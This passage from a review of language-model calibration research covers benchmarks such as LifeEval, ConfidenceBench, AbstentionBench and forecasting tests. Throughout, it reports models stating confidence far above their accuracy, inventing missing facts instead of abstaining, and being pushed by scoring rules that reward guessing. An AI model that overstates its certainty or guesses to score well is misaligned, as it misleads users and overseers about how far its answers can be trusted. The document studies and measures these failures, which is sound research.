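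Suppose that on half of its questions, a model's confidence equals its chance of being right. On the other half, its confidence is unrelated to the question and averages 60%. On a hard test, where the model is right 30% of the time, its mean confidence is 45%, halfway between 30% and 60%, so it is overconfident by 15 points. On an easy test, where it is right 90% of the time, its mean confidence is 75%, so it is underconfident by 15 points. On a medium test, where it is right 60% of the time, its mean confidence equals its accuracy.

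Across the three tests, this model's confidence and accuracy both average 60%, so it shows no general tendency to be overconfident. As with the two-category test, the overall gap depends partly on the mix of questions, and Michael and colleagues accept that this explains some of their 9-point gap. They suspect another cause is that a model can lack a relevant piece of knowledge without having any sign that it is missing, so nothing lowers its confidence.

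Noise alone can produce the hard-easy effect, so finding it in both people and models does not show that models copied it from human writing. How strongly a model's confidence responds to difficulty matters more for choosing between the two readings of that confidence. A speaker with a fixed manner would state the same confidence on every test, and would show the hard-easy effect in its most extreme form.

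The six question sets cannot measure this response cleanly because they differ in subject, format and length as well as difficulty, and the comparison between them was made after the fact. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, which varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same.

### Predicting an age at death

A LifeEval question might describe an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model predicts his age at death and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider range makes the question easier.

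The researchers then calculate the true probability from US life tables, which list, for each sex and age, the chance that a person who reaches that age will die before the next birthday. Call this chance q(i) for age i. A person who has reached age a must survive every year from a to i − 1 in order to reach age i, so the chance of doing so is

S(i) = (1 − q(a)) × (1 − q(a + 1)) × … × (1 − q(i − 1))

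The chance of dying at exactly age i is S(i) × q(i). If the model predicts age k with a range of r years, the true probability that it is right is the sum of these chances over the range:

P = Σ S(i) × q(i), for i from k − r to k + r

Suppose a woman has reached 90 and has a 20% chance of dying in each year from then on (the figures are invented). She dies at 90 with probability 0.2, at 91 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and at 92 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. A model that predicts she will die at 91, give or take a year, is right with probability 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.128 = 0.488, so it should state that confidence.

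Knowing a person's sex and present age isn't enough to predict when they will die, but life tables give the right probability of death within a given range, so the researchers can check each answer individually instead of grouping answers into bins. The question also specifies the reference class, which is everyone of that sex who has reached that age. Low confidence on a narrow range is therefore correct, even for a model that knows everything in the life tables.

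At the narrowest range, the models' confidence averaged 34.2% and the true probability 9.6%. At the widest, confidence averaged 80.5% and the true probability 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points between the two, a little over half of the 82-point rise in the true probability.

The averages hide large differences between models. The researchers summarised these differences with a slope that measures how much a model's overconfidence grows as the questions get harder. A slope of 0 means that confidence follows difficulty fully, and a slope of 1 means that it does not change with difficulty.

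| Model | Chance its predictions were right | Mean confidence | ECE | Slope | Confidences that were multiples of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 | 100% |
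| Average of 5 reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 | 61% |
| Average of 6 chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 | 91% |

Nearly every model came close to the best possible accuracy, which was only 56.8%, but the models differed in their confidence. Claude Haiku 3 predicted ages about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its ECE was ten times as high. Its slope of 1 means that its confidence stayed much the same whether the prompt allowed an error of 1 year or 20, as would be expected if its confidence were a learned style. The confidence of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the true probability closely.

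Rounding explains little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no preference for multiples of 5, which make up about a fifth of all whole percentages, while Claude Haiku 3 gave only multiples of 5. But rounding to the nearest 5% moves a number by at most 2.5 points, far less than the chat models' average error of 15 points. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 99% of its confidences and had an ECE of only 0.063.

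Some models may have done well by remembering the life tables, which are public. To check this, Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, itself one of the 11 models, read the reasoning in all the replies. It found clear use of specific table values in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies, 72% of DeepSeek-R1's and 50% of o3's, but in almost none from Claude Sonnet 3.7 or GPT-4o. Comparing those last two models is therefore more informative. Their predictions were equally good, but Sonnet 3.7's confidence responded much more strongly to the range. The reasoning models were also still better calibrated after the researchers removed every reply with any sign of the tables, with an average ECE of 0.044 against 0.133 for the other models. However, three of the five reasoning models then had fewer than 50 replies each.

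A good LifeEval score shows that a model can estimate a probability about the population and state it. Knowing whether it remembers a fact correctly is a different skill, and the results on the other sets suggest that a model can have the first skill without the second. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.33 on the logic puzzles and 0.45 on HaluEval. On the reading passages, o3 had an ECE of 0.22 because it was right 98% of the time but only 76% confident.

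Translation can also vary difficulty while keeping the content fixed. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used about 6,000 true and false statements in each of eight languages, 48,680 in all, with matching translations. Its measure of confidence compares the probability a model assigns to a statement after a description of factual text with the probability it assigns after a description of non-factual text. In English, the measure had an AUROC of 0.78 and an ECE of 0.158. In Hindi, the AUROC fell to 0.58, not far above guessing, but the ECE improved to 0.060. The Hindi Brier score was 0.248, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The measure looked better calibrated in Hindi because its scores were cautious, even though they barely separated true statements from false ones.

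### The same answer from the assistant or the user

If a model's confidence measures how likely a claim is to be true, it should depend very little on who made the claim. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on six open models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen3 4B and 30B, and Gemma 3 4B and 27B. They used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

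A chat model receives a conversation as text, with markers showing which turns are the user's and which are the assistant's. In one version of the experiment, the user's turn contained the question and its options, and the assistant's turn contained an answer, such as "B". The user then asked how confident the model was in its answer. In the other version, the question, the options and the same answer were all in the user's turn. The researchers inserted each of the four options as the answer in both versions, so the answers in the assistant's turn were not the model's own, and three out of four were wrong.

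The researchers measured confidence in three ways. One was P(True), the probability the model assigns to an answer being true when asked to judge it. The others were a percentage and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted into numbers.

| Measure of confidence | Rise when the answer stood in the assistant's turn: six open models | The same rise for GPT-5.2 |
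|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

All six open models were more confident in the assistant's answers on all three measures. On the percentage measure, the increase ranged from 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points in Qwen3 30B. The pattern also held on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without options, with average increases of 8 to 20 points. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, would produce the opposite effect.

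The two versions differed in wording as well as in the position of the answer. At least for the percentages and phrases, the prompt asked about "your answer" when the answer was in the assistant's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's. Some of the effect may come from that one word, but this would still be a response to whose answer it was rather than to its content.

In ordinary use, an answer in the assistant's turn is one to which the model assigned a high probability, so the model might reasonably treat the answer's position as a sign that it had grounds for that answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind. In their main experiment, however, this inference was mistaken because the researchers had chosen the answers. The model could also see the whole question and judge each option. The 18-point rise therefore means that a substantial part of the stated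 percentage depended on where the answer appeared in the conversation.

The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, and report that this lowers ECE by between 10 and 26 points on average, depending on the measure. Each question has four options and only one is right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the assistant's, and to between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. Confidence was so far above the correct level that lowering it equally for right and wrong answers would reduce the ECE. The researchers did not measure AUROC, so it is unclear whether the method makes models better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

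The finding also affects how to read the HaluEval results of Michael and colleagues, whose prompt told every model that the supplied answer was its own. Of those answers, 52% were right. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence in them averaged 96%, while o3's confidence averaged 54%. The experiment had no version that attributed the answers to someone else, so it can't show how much of Sonnet 4's overconfidence came from the attribution.

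### When several answers are right

Sampling agreement avoids asking the model about itself, but it can be low even when every answer is right, as the request for a prime number showed. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. In their example, a model answers 20 times when asked to name any over-the-counter headache drug. It gives 18 correct answers: "acetaminophen" 6 times and "ibuprofen" 12 times. Agreement on acetaminophen is only 30%, although it is a correct answer.

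The researchers built a test of 12,000 questions about awards, political offices, regions, rivers, languages and mathematics. Each question has exactly 1, 2, 4 or 6 right answers, in equal numbers. A typical question asks for one person who won a certain prize between two given years. Moving the years changes the number of right answers without changing the form of the question. They tested models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with 15 measures of confidence. Llama 3.1 70B gave these results:

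| Right answers per question | Accuracy | Sampling agreement | P(True) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 79.2% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 79.0% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 76.8% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 75.4% | 92.3% |

The model was right more often on questions with more right answers, but its answers agreed with each other less. Sampling agreement was 3 points above accuracy on questions with one right answer and 26 points below it on questions with six. Stated confidence hardly changed, and it was closer to accuracy on questions with six right answers only because accuracy rose towards it.

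Agreement fell more in larger models. When questions had six right answers instead of one, it was 15 points lower for Llama 3.1 70B and 6 points lower for the 8B version. Wang and colleagues counted the different answers each model gave with reasonable probability and found that larger models gave more. A model that has learned six winners of a prize can spread its replies across all six, while one that has learned only one winner repeats that name. Low agreement on such questions can therefore be a sign that a model has learned more.

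Even so, sampling agreement remained much better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.75 on a mixture of all the questions, down from 0.80 on those with a single right answer. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.56. The researchers raised the AUROC on the mixture slightly, to 0.77, by adding the token probabilities of the sampled answers. The total is high if the model has a few strong candidates, even when they differ, and low if it has many weak ones. Because the total measures confidence in the model's answers to the question as a group, a user cannot use it to decide which of them to trust. Two strong but false candidates would also produce a high total.

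Many philosophical requests, like the headache question, have several defensible answers. If someone asks ten times for an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, a model might reply that the theory demands too much of individuals, that it neglects fairness, or that one person's happiness is hard to compare with another's. The variety of these replies doesn't show how sure the model is that any of the objections succeeds.

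Varied answers to a question such as "Are there moral facts?" are harder to interpret. At most one of "yes" and "no" is correct on a given understanding of the question, so a model that alternates between them might be uncertain. It might also be reading "moral facts" in two ways, or presenting several respectable positions as a textbook would. Wang and colleagues could recognise harmless variety because they had a complete list of right answers. No such list exists for the question about moral facts, and agreement among sampled answers cannot by itself distinguish these cases. Asking the model to judge one precisely worded claim removes some of the ambiguity, but the judgement may then change with the source of the claim, as it did in the experiment on MMLU.

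### Newer models

None of these three experiments covers a model released in the second half of 2026. The newest model they include is GPT-5.2, which appears only in the test of the assistant's and the user's answers. Dai and Wang tested a somewhat more recent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiments provide no direct evidence about Claude Opus 5 or about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the most capable model the company has broadly deployed.

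Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published on 24 July to accompany Claude Opus 5, says that testers found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but it also hallucinated slightly more, meaning that it stated more false claims as fact. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), a newsletter article, also describes Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model.

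Accuracy and hallucination can both rise if a model declines fewer questions. Suppose an older model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 15 wrongly, and declines the other 35. A newer one declines only 20, answering 60 correctly and 20 wrongly.

The Decoder, a news site, reports that this is what happened with Opus 5. It cites Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, which found that Opus 5 has a hallucination rate of 50% and tends to answer even when unsure. For earlier models, *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* (Zieminski, 2026) quotes the same company's rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The company takes only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A rate of 86% therefore does not mean that GPT-5.5 gets 86% of its facts wrong.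 In the example above, the older model's rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%, and the newer one's is 20 out of 40, or 50%.

A hallucination rate therefore measures when a model answers rather than declines. Developers sometimes call this calibration too. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration among the model's honesty properties and explains it partly as not guessing when confidence is low. But a model could assign an answer only a 20% chance of being right and still give it, because its training rewarded attempts. Its hallucination rate would be high, but the confidence it stated when asked could still be accurate. The rates for Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 don't show how often either model is right when it says it is 70% sure.

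## Experiments on questions that cannot be answered

A model can't know what colour the kiosk in Lisbon was, but some confidence levels are still better than others. If the question lists four equally likely colours, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so the model should state 25%, or 50% if there are only two. Without a list, the right figure depends on how many answers are plausible. It might be 20% for a kiosk, since kiosks come in few colours, but about 0.3% for a stranger's birthday. At odds that low, "I don't know" is more useful to a user than a date. If the question has a false premise, as with Einstein's second Nobel Prize, the model should give every date 0%.

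Two estimates therefore go into a sensible confidence. Let a be the probability that the question has an answer of the kind it asks for, and c the probability that the model's answer is right if so. The probability that the answer is right is

p = a × c

If a model has 50% confidence that an event took place, and 90% confidence in its date assuming that it did, its overall confidence in the date should be 45%.

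### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the question

Wagner tested how well different signals support these two estimates in five small open models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5), using up to 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware for each model. Wagner trained simple classifiers to predict whether an answer was right and whether a question was answerable. Some classifiers used only the token probabilities of the answer, while others used the model's internal activity just before it began to answer.

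| Information given to the classifier | AUROC, right against wrong answers | AUROC, answerable against unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal activity | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The ranges cover the five models. A system that declined whenever token probability was low would avoid many wrong answers, but it would still answer many questions that have no answer. Asking the models directly whether they could answer correctly worked better for some of them. This method's AUROC for answerability was 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but no more than 0.66 for the Qwen models.

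The figures of 0.97 and above overstate the internal signal, because the wording of the SelfAware questions was enough on its own for an AUROC of 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of questions posted on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. About a quarter of CREPE's questions rest on a false assumption, and these resemble the others in subject and wording, so a classifier using only the words reached just 0.59. Internal activity gave 0.69 to 0.73, token probabilities gave 0.50 to 0.58, and asking the models whether the premise was sound gave 0.43 to 0.67. The models' internal activity therefore contains some information about false premises, but much less than the SelfAware results suggest.

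In a further experiment, Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Without this instruction, the model had objected to none of 120 questions with false premises. With it, the model objected to 74% of them, but also to 57% of 120 sound questions, in one case by denying that the ointment Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% of the questions with false premises and 78% of the sound ones. The instruction made both models object more often but did not make them good at telling the two kinds of question apart. When a classifier used Llama's internal activity to choose which questions would include the instruction, Llama objected to 42% of the questions with false premises and 14% of the sound ones.

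### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for a number instead. ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories, and every question has four options. The first author wrote them all by hand, and the researchers keep them private so that developers can't train models on them.

- Spatial reasoning: where is a marble after someone puts it into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table?
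- High-precision mathematics: take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456 and round to the nearest whole number.
- Word lookup: which word comes fifth in a given chapter of a *Harry Potter* novel?
- Unknowable: what colour was a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026?

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, counting GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort as three models. Each model answered every question three times, giving a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100. One volunteer answered the same questions once, with internet access and exactly one minute for each.

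As a baseline, ffrench-Constant and colleagues used someone who picks an option at random and always states 25%. This person is right a quarter of the time, with a squared error of 0.75², and wrong three quarters of the time, with a squared error of 0.25². The expected Brier score is

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1406 + 0.0469 = 0.1875

| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | Accuracy | ECE |
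|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| *Guessing at 25%* | *0.1875* | *25%* | *0* |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 |
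| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Five models scored worse than the guessing baseline, although all of them were right more than half the time. The baseline is a harsh standard for such models, because one that was right 67% of the time and always stated 67% would still score 0.22. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did noticeably worse than they would have done by always stating their own overall accuracy. The margin was small for Sonnet 4, but Flash-Lite clearly failed. Flash-Lite's confidences were mostly near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its answers were little more likely to be right when its confidence was high. Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its accuracy rose with its confidence.

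### What 25% meant

ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the better models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. Models usually stated about 25%, which looks like the ideal reply, but the better ones were right far more often than that. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall accuracy of 82.7% confirms that it beat 25%. Each of the four categories makes up a quarter of the test, so Gemini must have been right on at least 31% of the unknowable questions, even if it got everything else right. If it was right on 95% of the other questions, the figure is 46%.

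The answer options may have hinted at the correct answer. Someone writing three wrong colours for a question about a green kiosk may choose colours that kiosks rarely have, and a model trained on many descriptions of European streets could then beat the 25% expected by chance without knowing anything about this kiosk. In that case the questions were only partly unknowable, and 25% was too low a benchmark. The human tester answered 14 of 50 questions correctly (28%), which is evidence against an obvious hint, but the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 42%.

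Luck is another possible explanation, since a model with a true accuracy of 25% can score 37% on 50 questions by chance. Several models could have been lucky together, because models trained on similar text tend to favor the same option.

The 25% may be a default rather than a calculated estimate. The prompt explained that 25 means guessing at random among the four options, so a model only had to recognise that a question was unanswerable and copy that number. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's results fit this account, since it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-lookup questions but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. Recognising unanswerable questions is still useful, but it does not show that the model worked out its chance of being right. Researchers could test this by removing the explanation and changing the number of options. A calculated estimate should change to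 50% with two options and 10% with ten, while a default would stay at 25%. ConfidenceBench uses four options and the same explanation throughout.

Refusals can't explain the underconfidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, which would pull a model's measured accuracy towards 25%. But Claude and Gemini 3.1 models hardly ever refused, and most refusals by other models were to quote copyrighted books in the word-lookup questions. The rule makes the overall scores harder to interpret. The results table counts only replies that weren't refusals (488 out of 600 for GPT-5 Nano), so it is unclear whether Nano's Brier score of 0.133 includes the rest. Scoring a refusal as a guess also hides whether a model declined to answer or picked a letter.

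### Models that should decline

*AbstentionBench*, from researchers at Meta, measures that difference. It combines 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. A model should abstain when nobody knows the answer, a premise is false, the model's information is out of date, the answer depends on personal opinion, the question leaves out a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight is not given. A reply that adds a caveat or points out the missing detail counts as an abstention. Another model judges the replies, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

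The 20 models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their abstention rates on unanswerable questions ranged from nearly 100% on a small set of questions about famous unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama models with 405 billion parameters did barely better than those with 8 billion.

The researchers also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average and often invented the missing information. Abstention also dropped in mathematics and science, the subjects these models were trained for. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention stayed level or fell. Letting o1 reason for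 longer gave mixed results. These findings show that reasoning training can worsen abstention, at least in two open models, but they don't show that it always does.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the R1-Distill and Qwen3 families, on mathematics problems that had been made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key fact. One problem asks for the value of (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) without defining ⊗. The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. The prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked sufficient information, but abstention rates ranged from 17% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 54% for Qwen3-14B. When a model failed to abstain, it either made up the missing fact and solved the problem, or kept returning to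 the difficulty until it reached the length limit.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases in which a model had reasoned in circles, it correctly answered "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. They also asked the model to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and its explanations were often correct. But that request reveals that the problem has a flaw, so a correct explanation may only show that a model can find a flaw when told to look for one.

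Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity provide better evidence. By the end of the reasoning, most of them distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. Liu and colleagues used such a classifier to detect likely unanswerable problems and prompt the model to abstain. This raised Qwen3-14B's abstention rate from 54% to 78%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell by less than two points. The model's internal activity therefore contained usable information about whether a problem was answerable that its ordinary answers did not reflect.

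### Removing the right answer from newer models

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest comparable test of current models, using 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from papers on the Arctic. Each question has two versions, both with the option "I abstain from answering". The first version offers the right answer and three wrong ones. The second replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so a model that can identify the right answer in the first version should abstain in the second.

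| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by just 5 points on average, and the rise was statistically reliable only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Abstention differed far more between models. Astra and Sol come from the same company, yet one abstained on most questions and the other on almost none.

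Wilcox and colleagues call it false abstention when a model declines to answer even though the right answer is listed. But declining is reasonable if the model hasn't learned the finding, and Astra seems to have selected well which questions to answer. The published rates imply that, when the right answer was listed, Astra was right on about nine in ten of the questions it answered, while Sol, which answered nearly all of them, was right on fewer than six in ten.

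When the right answer was removed from the options, the share of questions Astra answered fell only from 37% to 26%. If it had known those findings independently of the options, it should have abstained on most of the questions it had previously answered. On many questions it probably chose the most plausible option, which works only when the right answer is on the list. Faulty questions could produce the same pattern. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

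A similar experiment in medicine shows how a test can mislabel a reasonable reply. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They tested GPT-5, GPT-4o and three smaller models, and report that some of the models persistently chose wrong options with high confidence. Those choices are errors, but the new option is also false, because the question still contains everything needed to answer it and only the answer is missing from the list.

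The same researchers added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and its stated confidence was slightly lower. Tahermazandarani and colleagues consider it a failure when a model's confidence does not respond to such uncertainty. But the warnings did not remove any details, so a model that could still answer the question had little reason to become less confident.

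### When it pays to guess

Whether a model should answer depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

p − k(1 − p)

by answering. This is better than 0 when p(1 + k) is greater than k, so the model should answer only if

p > k / (1 + k)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a model that loses 1 point for a wrong answer should answer when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. A blind guess among four options breaks even on average at a penalty of one third of a point.

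The rule uses the full probability p = a × c. A model that is 90% sure of an event's date if the event happened, but only 50% sure that it happened, has a p of 45%, so it should abstain when the penalty is 1. If it considered only how well the date fitted the question, it would answer. Wagner's results predict this mistake in systems that rely on token probability alone.

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, and any guess is better than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models work this way, giving 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a mistake or "I don't know". They compare two models with the same knowledge. Model A says when it is unsure, while model B always guesses. B ranks higher because some of its guesses are right, so developers who want high rankings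 have a reason to train models like B. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, even though the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why a base model produces false statements before anyone has rewarded it for guessing. Its training teaches it to imitate text, including text that gives people's birthdays. If nothing in its training reveals a particular birthday, an imitation must still put some date there, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong. To make this precise, they turn the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. They test the classifier on an equal mixture of valid statements and random false ones, and prove that

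rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are at that threshold. For birthdays, V/E is tiny. If δ is also small, as the researchers argue it is after ordinary training, a model can avoid false statements only where it can tell them from true ones. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

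The proposed remedy is to change how existing tests are scored and tell the model the new scoring rule. The United Nations University quotes an instruction to answer only above 75% confidence because a mistake loses 3 points, which matches the rule above. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala calls the goal behavioural calibration, meaning that the model should abstain whenever its confidence is below whatever target the user sets. The incentive argument explains why a model would guess a birthday instead of declining to answer, but not why it would sound sure, since it could add that the guess has a 0.3% chance of being right. The argument also doesn't show that models use their confidence to decide whether to abstain, which requires separate experiments.

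### Training a model to abstain

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) applied this scoring to Qwen3-14B. All the questions had known answers, so the only reason to abstain was that the model might be wrong. The researchers set thresholds of 65% and 85%, equivalent to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7 points, and tested several ways of meeting them. The simplest was to put the threshold in the prompt. Another was a filter that released an answer only if the original model's P(True), adjusted to match accuracy on 500 other questions, was above the threshold. The researchers also trained a separate copy of the model, called a selector, on 8,000 examples to predict whether an answer was right. Finally, they trained the answering model itself by reinforcement learning, rewarding its replies according to the scoring rule.

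The tests used 2,000 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. The results below combine both thresholds, and the last row shows the reinforcement-learning variant that scored best.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
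| P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The original model answered far too often even when the prompt stated the threshold. On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. It also ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.85 versus 0.78. At the 85% threshold, the filter released only 2 of 2,000 answers, while the selector released about a fifth.

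The selector was trained on TriviaQA, and its advantage only partly carried over to NQ-Open, where 57% of its released answers were right. That is below both thresholds, so it would have scored higher by always abstaining. Automatic grading accounts for some of the low score. In a sample of 150 replies from both datasets, Terven and colleagues found 40 right answers that the grader had marked wrong because the wording differed. Correcting those brought the selector's NQ-Open score closer to zero but not above it.

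The reinforcement-learning results varied so much between repeated runs that the researchers could not show that any design change they tested helped. One difficulty they point to is that the method compares each reply's reward with the average for other replies to the same question. If every reply is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards equally and the comparison stays the same, so the model can learn about the penalty for mistakes only from questions on which it sometimes abstains.

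### Forecasts

The answers to questions about future events are unknown when a model responds but become known later. Nobody can know today who will win next year's election, so an honest forecast gives a probability, which researchers can score once the votes are counted.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) collects published forecasting scores for models and people. On ForecastBench, a test of questions about future events, the best model that Zou and colleagues reported in 2024 had a Brier score of 0.136 without access to human forecasts and 0.122 with them. The general public scored about 0.12, and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored about 0.10. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The 2024 models therefore did much better than uninformed guessing and nearly as well as the general public, but a Brier score alone can't show whether superforecasters did better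 because of their calibration or their knowledge of the events.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of prediction-market questions, splits the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. It also compares events from before and after the end of each model's training text. A model may remember the outcome of an earlier event, so only the later events are sure to test its forecasting.

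## Surveys of models' philosophical views

The closest thing to an answer key for philosophical questions is a record of what professional philosophers think. Unlike election forecasts, questions such as whether there are moral facts are not expected to be settled by a later result. The largest such record is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, an online questionnaire of 100 questions. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, mostly from English-speaking countries, 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents could accept a view, lean towards it or give some other answer, such as proposing an alternative. The percentages below count accepting and leaning together.

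| Question | Most common answer | Main rival | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not depend on experience)? | Yes, 73% | No, 18% | 9% |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes, 62% | No, 26% | 12% |
| Newcomb's problem: take one box or two? | Two, 39% | One, 31% | 30% |
| Should you divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one? | Yes, 63% | No, 13% | 23% |
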